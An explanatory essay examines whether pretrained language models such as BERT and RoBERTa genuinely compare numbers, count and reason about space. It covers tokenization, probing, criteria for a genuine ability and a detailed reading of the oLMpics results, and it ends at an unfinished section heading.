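# Whether counting, number comparison and spatial reasoning in pretrained language models are genuine

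## What language models are and what the tests ask of them

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of writing to predict missing or upcoming pieces of text. Language models also answer questions about quantity and space, such as which of two numbers is larger, how many items a list holds, or which of two cities lies further east. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) found that the large version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, compared people's ages almost perfectly. But when the sentence gave birth years with numbers the size of ages, the model got the answer backwards, as if someone born in the year 24 were younger than someone born in the year 38. Mistakes like this raise the question of whether language models represent and use quantity and space or exploit patterns in wording and word frequency.

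### From text to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letter by letter. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens, which may be words, parts of words, digits or groups of digits. One common way to build the list of possible tokens, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new unit, for tens of thousands of rounds. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while a rare word such as "lowish" may be split into "low" and "ish".

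Tokenizers often have a separate rule for splitting numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes two such rules. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5 splits a string of digits into groups of three from the left and puts any remaining digits into a shorter final token. Google's Gemma 3 makes each digit a separate token. GPT-5 therefore receives 12345 as "123" and "45", while Gemma 3 receives it as five tokens. The token "123" represents 123 in the number 123 but 12,300 in 12345. Because the token is the same in both numbers, a model has to work out its value from the neighbouring tokens.

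The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Before training, these vectors are random, so the vector for "8" is no more likely to resemble the one for "9" than the one for "teapot". If the vectors for number tokens are later ordered by numerical value, training on text produced that order.

### Layers and hidden states

BERT, RoBERTa and the GPT models are all transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which takes in one vector per token and outputs a revised vector for each. In the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, each vector holds 1,024 numbers. Within a layer, the attention step computes how much weight each token should give to the other tokens, then adds a mixture of information from them, in those proportions, to the token's own vector. The feed-forward step then passes each token's vector separately through a small neural network. The resulting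 vector is the token's hidden state at that layer.

The token "24" starts with the same vector in "she is 24 years old" and "the village is 24 miles away". After a few layers its hidden states differ, because attention has mixed in "years old" in one sentence and "miles away" in the other.

After the last layer, a final component turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *s*ᵢ, its probability is e^(*s*ᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(*s*ⱼ) over all candidate tokens *j*. Many tests allow only a few candidates. If the only candidates are "younger", with a score of 2, and "older", with a score of 1, their probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. The experimenter records the more probable candidate, "younger", as the model's answer, and would do so even if the margin were tiny.

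### What each stage of training adds

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and it comes in two main forms. BERT and RoBERTa are masked-word models. Training blanks out some of the words in a passage, and the model learns to assign a high probability to the missing ones. (RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on ten times as much data.) The GPT models are next-word models, which predict each token only from the tokens before it, whereas a masked-word model can use the words on both sides of the gap (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*). This difference matters for a task like counting. In a next-word model, the hidden state of the third item in a list cannot contain any information about the fourth, so the model can compute the total only towards the end of the list.

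Both forms of pretraining use the same penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives one of about 4.6. After each batch of text, training slightly changes the model's weights, its millions or billions of adjustable numbers, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

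This penalty is not defined in terms of quantity. If "younger" is blanked out in the sentence "Anna is 24 and her sister is 31, so Anna is the younger one", a program can do well by comparing 24 with 31, or merely by having learned that "younger" tends to appear near numbers in the twenties. Programs of both kinds may receive exactly the same penalty on this sentence, so telling them apart requires other sentences.

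Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of one task, such as a few thousand age comparisons with their answers. It may adjust all the weights or only a small part of the network at the top. Either way, it makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that does well afterwards may have learned the task from these examples rather than from pretraining.

Prompting tests a model without changing its weights. The experimenter words the task so that the answer naturally continues the text or fills a gap in it, then records what the model predicts. If the prompt includes no worked examples and the model has had no training on the task, the test is zero-shot. A good zero-shot score from a model that has only been pretrained is fairly direct evidence about what it learned in pretraining. A bad score is harder to interpret, because the prompt's phrasing may have been unlike anything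 in the training text.

A language model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, has only learned to predict the next word, so it may well follow a quiz question with another quiz question. Developers therefore add chat training, first on sample conversations and then on judgments about which of two replies is better. This produces the kind of model most people have used. Many recent models have gone through a further stage that, as Bie and colleagues describe it, trains them to carry out a series of intermediate operations before the final answer. Such a "reasoning" model can count a list by writing "1: apple, 2: banana" and so on, and some products also let the model run a short computer program. Both are good ways to get a right answer, but they make it harder to tell what the model had already learned from predicting text.

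### Static word vectors and probes

Before transformers became common, researchers often represented each word by a static word vector, a fixed list of numbers learned from which other words occur near it. For example, counting how often each city's name occurs near "snow" and near "beach" in a collection of travel writing might give the vectors (9, 1) for Oslo, (8, 1) for Helsinki and (1, 9) for Lisbon. Oslo and Helsinki are then close together and Lisbon is far from both, although no one supplied any geographic information. Real static vectors, such as the GloVe set, compress counts over a vocabulary of many thousands of words into perhaps 50 or 300 numbers per word. The vector for "Oslo" is the same in every sentence, so it cannot show whether a question is about the colder city or the warmer one. Static vectors are therefore a useful baseline, because anything a simple program can do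 with them does not require the contextual processing of a language model's layers.

To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers train a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts some quantity from the hidden state. Imagine a tiny language model whose hidden states hold only two numbers. The hidden state is (0.2, 1.1) for the token "10", (0.4, 0.3) for "20" and (0.6, 0.9) for "30". Fitting a linear probe to these examples gives a weight of 50 on the first entry and 0 on the second, which turns the pairs into 10, 20 and 30. The researcher then tries the probe on a token that wasn't used to fit it. If the hidden state for "40" is (0.8, 0.5), the probe returns 40, so magnitude is decodable from the hidden states, although the language model may not use it. A linear probe for a real model likewise computes **w** · **h** + *b*, where **h** is the hidden state and the weights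 **w** and the constant *b* are fitted to examples.

### The four kinds of task

In the simplest tests, the model compares two numbers. In a typical item from Talmor and colleagues, the speaker is 35, the sentence mentions a 21-year-old, and the model has to fill a gap with "younger" or "older". Some versions leave out the digits and ask whether an airplane is larger or smaller than a house, so the model must have learned about their sizes in pretraining. Others keep the digits but use misleading notation. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) uses the pair 9.11 and 9.9, in which 9.11 has more digits but is the smaller number, although it would come after 9.9 in software versions or book sections.

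In a counting task, the model receives a collection and must report how many items it contains. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, put a list such as "the quick brown fox" in brackets, ask how many items it has and accept only an integer, here 4. The choice of items changes the task considerably. Counting the letters in "strawberry" is awkward for a model whose tokenizer encodes the word as one or two tokens, because the letters are not separate units in its input. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, use a row of identical symbols, so a note made halfway through the row cannot be matched to its place.

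Questions about places and distances require geographical knowledge that the prompt does not supply. For example, a model may be asked whether Vienna or Prague lies further east. The answer is Vienna, by about two degrees of longitude, but a model that relied on word associations could easily choose Prague, because decades of Cold War writing put Prague in the East and Vienna in the West. Other questions are about a city's coordinates or the distance between two cities. To answer consistently for pairs of cities that no text compares, a model would need something that functions like a map.

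When a test describes a scene, everything relevant is in the prompt, so the model has nothing to recall. For example, the prompt might say that the lamp stands to the left of the book and the book stands to the left of the cup, then ask where the cup is from the lamp. The answer is to the right, though the description never uses the word "right". The model has to track which objects each "left" relates, combine the two statements and reverse the result. Because the experimenter invented the arrangement, memorised facts about lamps and cups don't help, but learned patterns of wording still might.

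### Why proofs of hard theorems do not settle the question

By late 2026 it may seem odd to ask whether language models can tell which of two numbers is larger. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that several independent programs have checked the proof and found it valid.

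Those programs could check the proof without any record of how Alpöge and Claude had found it, because a theorem holds if every step of its proof is valid, whether the idea came from insight, imitation or blind search. The word "younger" comes with no steps to check. A model may produce it by comparing 21 with 35, by recalling similar sentences, or through a slight general preference for one word over the other, and with two options, random guessing gets about half the answers right. A single right answer doesn't show how the model produced it, so researchers have to infer this from the pattern of answers across many items or from the hidden states.

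Strength in hard mathematics also does not guarantee that a language model is good at easy tasks. In people the two go together, because the rest of mathematics builds partly on arithmetic, as Bie and colleagues point out. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, solved an open problem from a 2022 conference on learning theory and can write code that simulates the flow of fluids. Yet *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports that it gave the wrong answer when asked whether the string 11000 contains an even or an odd number of ones. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that the abilities behind the Riemann proof do not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

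Developers keep the weights of most of the strongest models private, so outside researchers can query these models but cannot read their hidden states. Dai and Fan tested 205 models on their counting task but looked for the count inside only six, all with public weights.

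## What would make an ability genuine

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 plus 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it has not added the two numbers. Splitting "genuine" into five criteria helps identify what is missing in such cases.

An ability holds for unfamiliar values if the model does about as well on numbers, places or arrangements it has rarely or never seen as on common ones, when the rest of the question stays the same. A model that can pick the older of two trees aged 21 and 35 should also be able to when they are aged 2,140 and 3,512. Any such claim should state the range of values it covers, because no physical system can compare numbers of unlimited length.

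An answer follows the wording if it changes whenever a new wording changes the right answer, and otherwise stays the same. For example, if a question asks which of two numbers belongs to the younger person, the answer should switch from the smaller number to the larger when the numbers are described as birth years instead of ages, but it should stay the same when "my sister" is replaced with "my neighbour".

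A model has an internal representation of a quantity if its hidden states vary systematically with the quantity, and not only with the digits or words used to write it. For example, "12" and "a dozen" should produce hidden states that have something in common. To show this, a researcher needs a probe that works on values it wasn't trained on and scores higher than it could from simple features of the text, such as the number of digits.

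The representation has a causal use if changing it changes the answer to match. Suppose a model is comparing a 21-year-old with a speaker aged 35. If an experimenter alters the model's hidden states to represent 41 instead of 21, the answer should switch from "younger" to "older". If the altered states represent 25, the answer should still be "younger". Chen, Grimm and colleagues explain in *Machine understanding* (2026) why a representation without this effect would not be enough. People would hesitate to say that someone who kept misapplying Newton's law of gravitation understood it, even if researchers found the law encoded in that person's brain.

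Finally, an ability comes from pretraining if the model has it before any fine-tuning, without worked examples in the prompt or help from an outside program. A model that learned to compare numbers only in fine-tuning fails this criterion, even though it really can compare them.

Philosophers disagree about which of these would amount to understanding. Ability-based accounts, as Chen and colleagues call them, hold that understanding consists in what a system can do, so the natural tests use new values and new wordings. Model-based accounts hold that it consists in what is inside the system. Either kind may also require a certain history or conscious experience. None of the five criteria concerns experience, and a system could perhaps meet them all without being conscious.

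### Cases that pull the criteria apart

A program that compares whole numbers from 1 to 100 by looking up the answer needs 9,900 entries, one for each ordered pair of different numbers. It makes no mistakes within that range but cannot compare 101 with anything. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, deny that a giant table of memorised sums would be competence at addition, because it could not be extended to new cases. Harding and Sharadin, however, allow that someone who had memorised every Ming dynasty vase could fairly claim to be able to detect forgeries. These positions are compatible because the set of Ming vases is finite and the set of numbers is not, with about a trillion ordered pairs below one million alone.

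The table also shows that a system can represent information without using it. In the row for 35, exactly 34 entries read "larger", so anyone who counted them could recover the size of the number, but the program reads only one entry and never counts them.

A program that looks up stored answers can score higher on a test than one that applies a rule. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One stores past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. But only the second program can give an answer for a time that nobody has measured.

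A pocket calculator gives correct answers for numbers nobody has typed into it before, up to the limit of its display. Its circuits hold each number as a pattern of voltages, and changing the pattern would change the result. But it can't process a question written in words, so a person has to turn "how much older is Anna?" into key presses. Few people would say that a calculator understands numbers, so representing and using a quantity must require less than understanding in the everyday sense.

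In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Questioners unknowingly tended to lean forward to watch the hoof and straighten up slightly at the right number of taps, and Hans stopped tapping when they did. As long as the questioner knew the answer, Hans could do well on new sums and reworded questions. Success with unfamiliar values and new wordings is therefore weak evidence of a genuine ability until the experimenter has removed other cues to the answer.

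A test's wording may give a language model cues as useful as those from watching a questioner. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test in which BERT chose which of two statements was consistent with an argument, and scored nearly as well as people. Other researchers found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right statement. When they altered the items to remove this cue, BERT did little better than guessing.

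Many two- and three-year-olds can recite the number words up to ten but give a handful of sweets when someone asks for four. Such a child may well notice that one heap of sweets is bigger than another, so a sense of quantity can exist without being connected to the number words. An adult has that connection but, given half a second to choose the larger of 9.11 and 9.9, may still pick 9.11 and see the mistake a moment later.

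The table below applies the criteria to all five cases. Since only language models have pretraining, the last column shows whether the ability existed before the test.

| Case | Unfamiliar values | Follows the wording | Represents the quantity | Uses it to answer | Existed before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table up to 100 | No | Only wordings with their own entries | Recoverable from whole rows | No | Yes |
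| Pocket calculator | Yes, within its display | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clever Hans | Only with the cue | Only with the cue | No evidence | No evidence | Only the response to the cue |
| Child reciting number words | No | No | Perhaps, apart from the words | No | Only the recital |
| Adult in a hurry | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

### From failure on unusual values to a missing ability

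The adult in a hurry is awkward for a common argument against language models, which starts from their mistakes. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out its general form. Applied to the age comparisons of Talmor and colleagues, it goes like this:

1. If a model can compare quantities, it should succeed at every kind of task for which comparing quantities is enough.
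2. RoBERTa fails at such a task when the sentence gives birth years with numbers the size of ages.
3. So comparing quantities is probably not the best explanation of its success with ordinary ages.

This conclusion lowers confidence that the model has the ability but does not prove that the ability is absent. Inferring from a failed test that the model cannot compare numbers requires a stronger first premise than anyone has defended.

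The distinction between competence and performance complicates even the weaker premise. Competence is what a system can do under good conditions, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction for speakers of a language, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to machines. Babies may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists show them puppet shows, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating object surprised them.

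Firestone does not use the distinction to excuse every failure. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak English because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. Because he failed even with the vocal obstacle removed, it became more likely that the competence was missing.

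Millière and Rathkopf list several obstacles that can make a language model fail at something it is able to do. A question may demand an extra skill. In experiments by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, models often did worse when a prompt asked which of two sentences was better English than when the experimenters compared the probabilities of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also notes that base models may be unable to reply in the required format while still giving the right completion a higher probability. A competing process can also interfere. Small transformers trained to add the way hours add on a clock face had already formed a general procedure for the task while memorised answers were still spoiling their results on new sums.

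Some tests also demand more of models than of people. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a study in which people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models took the test zero-shot. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. The examples make the comparison fairer, but they may also have taught the models part of the task, which makes it harder to tell what the models learned in pretraining. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem because it adds nothing to the prompt.

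If an experimenter asks about trees aged 21 and 35 and trees aged 2140 and 3512 in exactly the same words, a problem with the format should lower accuracy on both questions. To explain a drop on the larger ages, a defender of the model has to name an obstacle that gets worse as the values become less familiar. Tokenization is a plausible one, because a tokenizer may give 35 a single token and split 3512 into two. Without some such explanation, a large drop in accuracy on unfamiliar values is good evidence that the model had been relying on familiar ones.

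The premise about RoBERTa is also doubtful because comparing quantities is not enough to answer the question about birth years. The model must then reverse the result to account for "born in". A model that compared 24 with 38 perfectly but ignored "born in" would give the same wrong answers as RoBERTa, and so would a model that had only learned to put "younger" near small numbers. The failure shows that RoBERTa's answers did not follow the wording, but it does not show whether RoBERTa represented the size of the numbers.

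Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a similar confusion in tests of whether models can keep track of what other people believe. In one story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 could pass this test but fail when the bag was transparent. Later researchers found that many errors of this kind disappeared once the prompt spelled out what the change implied, for instance that the person could see the popcorn. In those cases, the models could represent beliefs well enough but failed to work out what follows from the bag being transparent.

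People make comparable mistakes without anyone doubting their abilities. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with language models that give the standard answer to a well-known riddle even after someone has changed the facts in it. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against judging machines by an inflated picture of human competence, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". The parallel is useful but limited, because a person who says "two" has shown many times that they can count. A model needs a comparable record before we excuse its mistakes in the same way.

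Abilities also come in degrees. A model that compares numbers reliably up to 10,000 and performs at chance above that can compare numbers, but only over a limited range, much as some people can add two-digit numbers in their heads but not four-digit ones. Where the limit falls matters, because memorisation is a more likely explanation for the model's success if accuracy drops as soon as numbers stop being common in text than if it drops when they reach a certain length.

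### From word statistics to "not about quantity"

Another argument does not depend on mistakes at all, and would apply even to a model that never made one:

1. In pretraining, a language model learns only from the form of text, meaning the words and symbols and the patterns in which they occur.
2. Language is about quantities or places only through a relation to something outside language.
3. No system can learn that relation from form alone.
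4. So nothing a language model learns in pretraining is about quantities or places.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make the best case for this view. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as recovering that intention from the expression. They then imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies very accurately, though it has never seen anything on the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It manages small talk well enough, but when the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and could not build one. More messages would improve its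 predictions, but it would still not have seen the objects they describe.

Mitchell and Krakauer report that some sceptics compare language models to libraries, which contain knowledge but don't understand it. Others point out that a model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt one. In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in natural language processing, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer also worry that, because very large models can learn so many correlations, any test may contain some that allow a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding.

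Text-only pretraining does expose models only to form, but less follows from this than sceptics tend to assume. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting the token after "2 + 2 =" is itself an arithmetic task, so training on prediction does not rule out learning to add. Keller and Eisenmann likewise argue that people misunderstand optimisation when they infer from the simple training objective that a model merely memorises. Knowing that an ability was learned from word statistics does not settle whether it holds for unfamiliar values, follows the wording, or rests on a representation that the model uses.

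Some philosophers accept that meaning requires a relation to the world and argue that language models have one. People today can refer to Napoleon because their use of his name goes back, through other speakers, to people who met him. Chen and colleagues describe a view on which language models are connected to Napoleon, and to strawberries, through the people who wrote their training text. Critics reply that a suitable connection also needs senses and movement, or an intention to communicate. This dispute is hard to settle by experiment because both sides could agree about every answer a model gives and every hidden state inside it.

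The claim that a model cannot learn the relation from form alone is weaker for numbers than for coconuts. Bender and Koller's second thought experiment is about a model trained on Java programs. They take a program's meaning to be the way it turns inputs into outputs, and they assume the training data contain no sample inputs or outputs. Ordinary writing about numbers is full of them. "7 + 5 = 12" gives two inputs and an output, and someone writing about two sisters' ages often says which one is younger. Text also contains quantities themselves. The octopus has never received a coconut, but a model that processes a list of four names has received four of something.

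Places are a harder case because their names don't show where they are. A text-only model can learn that Vienna is east of Prague only from what people write about the two cities, including coordinates, journeys and weather. Researchers can test whether the statistics of such writing preserve enough of the layout to recover a map.

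## The oLMpics tests and what pretraining supplied

Alon Talmor, Yanai Elazar, Yoav Goldberg and Jonathan Berant built oLMpics mainly around one of the five criteria, origin in pretraining. At the time, researchers usually found out what a model had learned by training a probe on its hidden states, so a high score could reflect either pretraining or the extra training. Talmor and colleagues wanted to separate the two. They tested five models: the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and BERT with whole-word masking, a BERT-large variant trained to fill in whole words instead of single tokens.

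### Eight tasks and a forced choice

The tasks involve comparing quantities, handling negation, combining properties or chaining facts. The table gives a shortened example of each, with accuracies in per cent. The "zero-shot" and "after training" columns are for RoBERTa-large, and "after training" means its best score with at most 4,000 examples of the task. The baseline is a network with the same task training that uses static word vectors.

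| Task | Example (answer) | Chance | Zero-shot | After training | Baseline after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age comparison | A 21-year-old is ___ than me, if I am 35 (younger) | 50 | 98 | 100 | 79 |
| Object comparison | An airplane is ___ than a house (larger) | 50 | 84 | 91 | 74 |
| Always-never | A chicken ___ has horns (never) | 20 | 14 | 55 | 56 |
| Antonym negation | It was ___ hot, it was really cold (not) | 50 | 75 | 91 | 80 |
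| Property conjunction | What is at hand and used for writing? (pen) | 33 | – | 87 | 49 |
| Taxonomy conjunction | A ferry and a floatplane are both a type of ___ (vehicle) | 33 | 45 | 56 | 47 |
| Encyclopedic composition | When did Junior Cony's band first form? (1978) | 33 | – | 50 | 54 |
| Multi-hop comparison | Of a 23-, a 38- and a 31-year-old, the ___ is oldest (second) | 33 | 29 | 49 | 48 |

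Two of the authors answered questions from each task themselves and got between 85% and 100% right, depending on the task.

In six of the tasks, the model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two to five candidate words, each a single token. Before the softmax, the experimenters add minus infinity to the score of every other word in the vocabulary, which makes the probability of those words zero. The model therefore always picks a candidate, even if it originally gave every candidate a tiny probability.

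The property and encyclopedic questions can have answers longer than one token, such as "street sign". For these, a new network scores each pair of question and possible answer. The network starts with random weights and is useless before training, so these two tasks have no zero-shot scores.

### Separating pretraining from task training

Talmor and colleagues generated their test sentences automatically, and some are ungrammatical ("the size of a airplane"), which could lower a zero-shot score. They therefore also trained the models on seven sets of 62 to 4,000 examples and plotted accuracy against the number of examples. In the gap-filling tasks, this training changed only the small network that turns a hidden state into word scores, not the hidden states themselves. If the hidden states already held what the task required, a few examples should be enough for the model to adapt to the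 unfamiliar wording.

oLMpics turns each learning curve into one number by taking a weighted average of the seven accuracies, with weights falling from 0.23 for 62 examples to 0.07 for 4,000. Suppose one model scores 90% after 62 examples, 95% after 125 and 100% from then on. Its average is 97. A second model that stays at 50% up to 250 examples and then climbs through 60%, 80% and 95% to 100% averages 62.

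The small network might still learn the task without help from pretraining. Talmor and colleagues added two controls to detect this. The no-language control removes nearly all the words. An age question becomes "24 ___ 55", and the model must learn to answer "blah" for "older" and "ya" for "younger". If a model learns this as quickly as it learns the full question, its success probably comes from the new examples, because pretraining gave it no reason to connect "blah" with age. The perturbed-language control keeps the sentence but replaces its key words with nonsense, so that "than me in age" becomes "blah me in da". If accuracy hardly drops, the model was not relying on what it had learned about "than" and "age". These controls are related to control tasks for probes, which pair words with random labels.

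On the full age questions, RoBERTa-large averaged 98 over its learning curve. It lost 31 points when nonsense replaced the key words and fell to chance on the bare numbers. The small network could not learn to compare numbers from thousands of bare pairs, so the comparison RoBERTa-large made in full sentences must already have been available in its hidden states. BERT with whole-word masking averaged 82 and lost only 13 and 15 points under the same two controls, which suggests it learned much of the task from the examples.

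Neither control can show that a model interprets the sentence correctly. A large drop in accuracy means that the model depends on certain words, but that would also be true of a model that simply answered "younger" for the smaller number whenever the words "year old" appeared.

### Comparing ages

Without task training, RoBERTa-large answered 98% of the age questions correctly, BERT with whole-word masking 70%, and BERT-large 50%, which is chance. A program that ignored the speaker's age and answered "younger" whenever the other person was 26 or under would be right 76% of the time over all pairs of different ages from 15 to 38. A model could therefore score 70% without comparing the ages, but it would have to use both ages to score 98%.

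For the learning curves, Talmor and colleagues trained the models on ages from 43 to 120 and tested them on ages from 15 to 38, so memorising pairs from the task training could not help. This does not show that the ability holds for unfamiliar values, because ages from 15 to 38 are common in ordinary writing and RoBERTa must have processed many sentences about them in pretraining.

oLMpics then varied the sentence and the numbers separately. One sentence compares people by their age in years, and the other by their year of birth. The table shows how RoBERTa-large performed on each combination, again zero-shot.

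| Sentence | Numbers like 24 and 38 | Numbers like 1980 and 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| "… year old" | 98% right | Always answers "older" |
| "born in …" | 12% right | 76% right |

The 76% for real birth years does not establish that the model follows the wording, because for years between 1920 and 2000, a program that only checked whether the first year was before 1960 would do about as well. Nor did the words "born in" reverse the answers by themselves, since the model scored 12% when the sentence contained those words but used numbers the size of ages. The model mostly treated the larger birth year as belonging to the younger person, which is correct, but it treated the larger age-sized number as belonging to the older person, whatever the sentence said.

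A score of 12% is more informative here than 50% would have been. A model can get 50% by guessing, or by giving the same answer every time, as RoBERTa-large did when the sentence described people who were 1,980 years old. To get only 12% right in a choice between two words, a model has to order the numbers correctly in almost nine cases out of ten and then choose the wrong word. The imaginary program that uses only the first number would get 24% of the birth-year questions right if the pairs were spread evenly over the same range of values. RoBERTa-large did worse than that, so it must have used both numbers, ordering the values but ignoring "born in".

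In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) traced a below-chance score on a different task to a cause inside the model. They used unfinished sentences that name two people, one of them twice. If Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone, the next word should be "Mary". They studied Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved throughout pretraining. Early in training, a Pythia model with 160 million weights gave the right name the higher probability in only 32% of cases, even though its general text prediction was steadily improving. Some of its attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, were copying the repeated name into the prediction. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of these heads with an average from other sentences, the bias toward the wrong name weakened. Another head, which suppresses the repeated name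 in the finished model, still had almost no effect at that stage.

RoBERTa's birth-year mistakes could have a similar explanation. It may have a procedure for ordering the numbers but no mechanism strong enough to reverse the result when the sentence requires it. Confirming this would require intervening on RoBERTa's own hidden states.

### Object sizes, "never" and three ages

For the object comparisons, Talmor and colleagues took typical sizes from an existing collection of measurements, corrected the errors by hand and grouped the objects by size. They trained the models on animals and tested them on other things, from nails to the sun. RoBERTa-large got 84% right before any of this training. The other four models scored between 50% and 56%, and after training they did roughly as well as the baseline.

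The paper also prints RoBERTa-large's answers for eight objects, with each pair in both orders. Most are right, but for nine of the 28 pairs the model gives the same answer in both orders. For example, its answers make a laptop larger than a table and a table larger than a laptop, and they do the same with a city and the sun. A model that gave each word one fixed size score, which would be enough for a perfect result here, could not produce these contradictions. In eight of the nine pairs the repeated answer is "larger", so whichever object comes first is treated as bigger. RoBERTa-large clearly learned a good deal about sizes in pretraining, but its answers do not form a consistent ordering.

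In the always-never task, the model chooses whether something is true "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always". Crowdworkers supplied the correct answers. Zero-shot scores ranged from 10% to 22%, with chance at 20%, and always choosing the most common answer would have scored 36%. After training, the best language model reached 57% and the baseline 56%. RoBERTa-large stayed below the baseline throughout the learning curve, and removing nearly all the words lowered its score by only 5 points. Nearly all of the models' ability on this task came from the task training.

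Pretraining may even have been misleading here, because people tend not to write down what everyone knows. When Talmor and colleagues had RoBERTa-large complete the phrase "Cats usually drink", its top choice was "coffee". People often write about drinking coffee but rarely write that cats don't drink it.

In their closing summary, Talmor and colleagues nevertheless list always-never, along with object sizes and antonyms, as a task on which RoBERTa-large performed well. Their results tables show no such success on always-never, but they do show it on age comparison, which the list omits. Talmor and colleagues probably wrote "always-never" when they meant "age comparison".

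Multi-hop comparison extends the age task to three people, and the model has to identify whether the oldest was listed first, second or third. RoBERTa-large got 29% right before training, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. Its best score after training was 49%, against 48% for the baseline. The format does not seem to be the main problem, because "first", "second" and "third" were all among the model's ten most probable words for the gap. BERT with whole-word masking reached 65%, but only after training on close to 4,000 examples.

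The models also neglected part of the sentence in tasks unrelated to numbers. Asked what a crow and a horse are both a type of, they typically answered "bird" instead of "animal". They chose a wrong answer about 80% of the time when it was more closely related to one of the two things than the right answer was. RoBERTa-large's birth-year answers fit this pattern, in which one strong association decides the answer and the rest of the sentence has little effect.

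### What a good score shows

According to Talmor and colleagues, a model that does well on a task zero-shot has the skill the task tests, but a model that does badly may still have the skill and have failed because of the phrasing.

The birth-year experiments in oLMpics count against the claim about success. Applied to the 98% result, the claim implies that RoBERTa-large can compare people's ages, so we would expect the model to cope when the sentence gives birth years. The claim can hold only if the skill is much narrower, such as "ordering two ordinary ages in a sentence of this form". oLMpics largely accepts this in its discussion, where it calls the abilities context-dependent.

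The choice of phrasing is another reason for caution. For each task, oLMpics tried several phrasings by hand and kept the one with the highest average zero-shot accuracy across the models. This avoids penalising models for a clumsy question, but the published scores are therefore for a favourable wording. If a model scored 98% with one phrasing and 60% with four others, a reader would learn only about the 98%. Failures are also harder to interpret, because the phrasing with the best average may suit RoBERTa but not BERT.

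More recent experiments vary the phrasing systematically. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) varies whether each comparison of measurements is about the larger or the smaller quantity, whether the quantities come before or after the question, and whether the unit is written "cm" or "centimeter". A model that ignored whether the question was about the larger or the smaller quantity, as RoBERTa-large ignored "born in", would do well on one half of such a test and badly on the other.

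The claim about failure holds up better, at least for zero-shot scores, but the learning curves make some failures more informative. On always-never, the models had up to 1,000 examples to get used to the wording, and a network with static word vectors still matched them. Unfamiliar phrasing therefore probably doesn't explain the failure, and it is reasonable to conclude that pretraining supplied very little.

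Talmor and colleagues also considered whether RoBERTa beat BERT only because its training text contained more of the words used in the tests. They estimated how common each task's content words were in the two models' training text and compared this with which model did better. The correlation was only 0.22, so word frequency does not explain much of the difference. But this check covers only single words, so it would miss a difference in how often whole phrases such as "younger than me" appeared in the training text.

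### Twenty-nine more models

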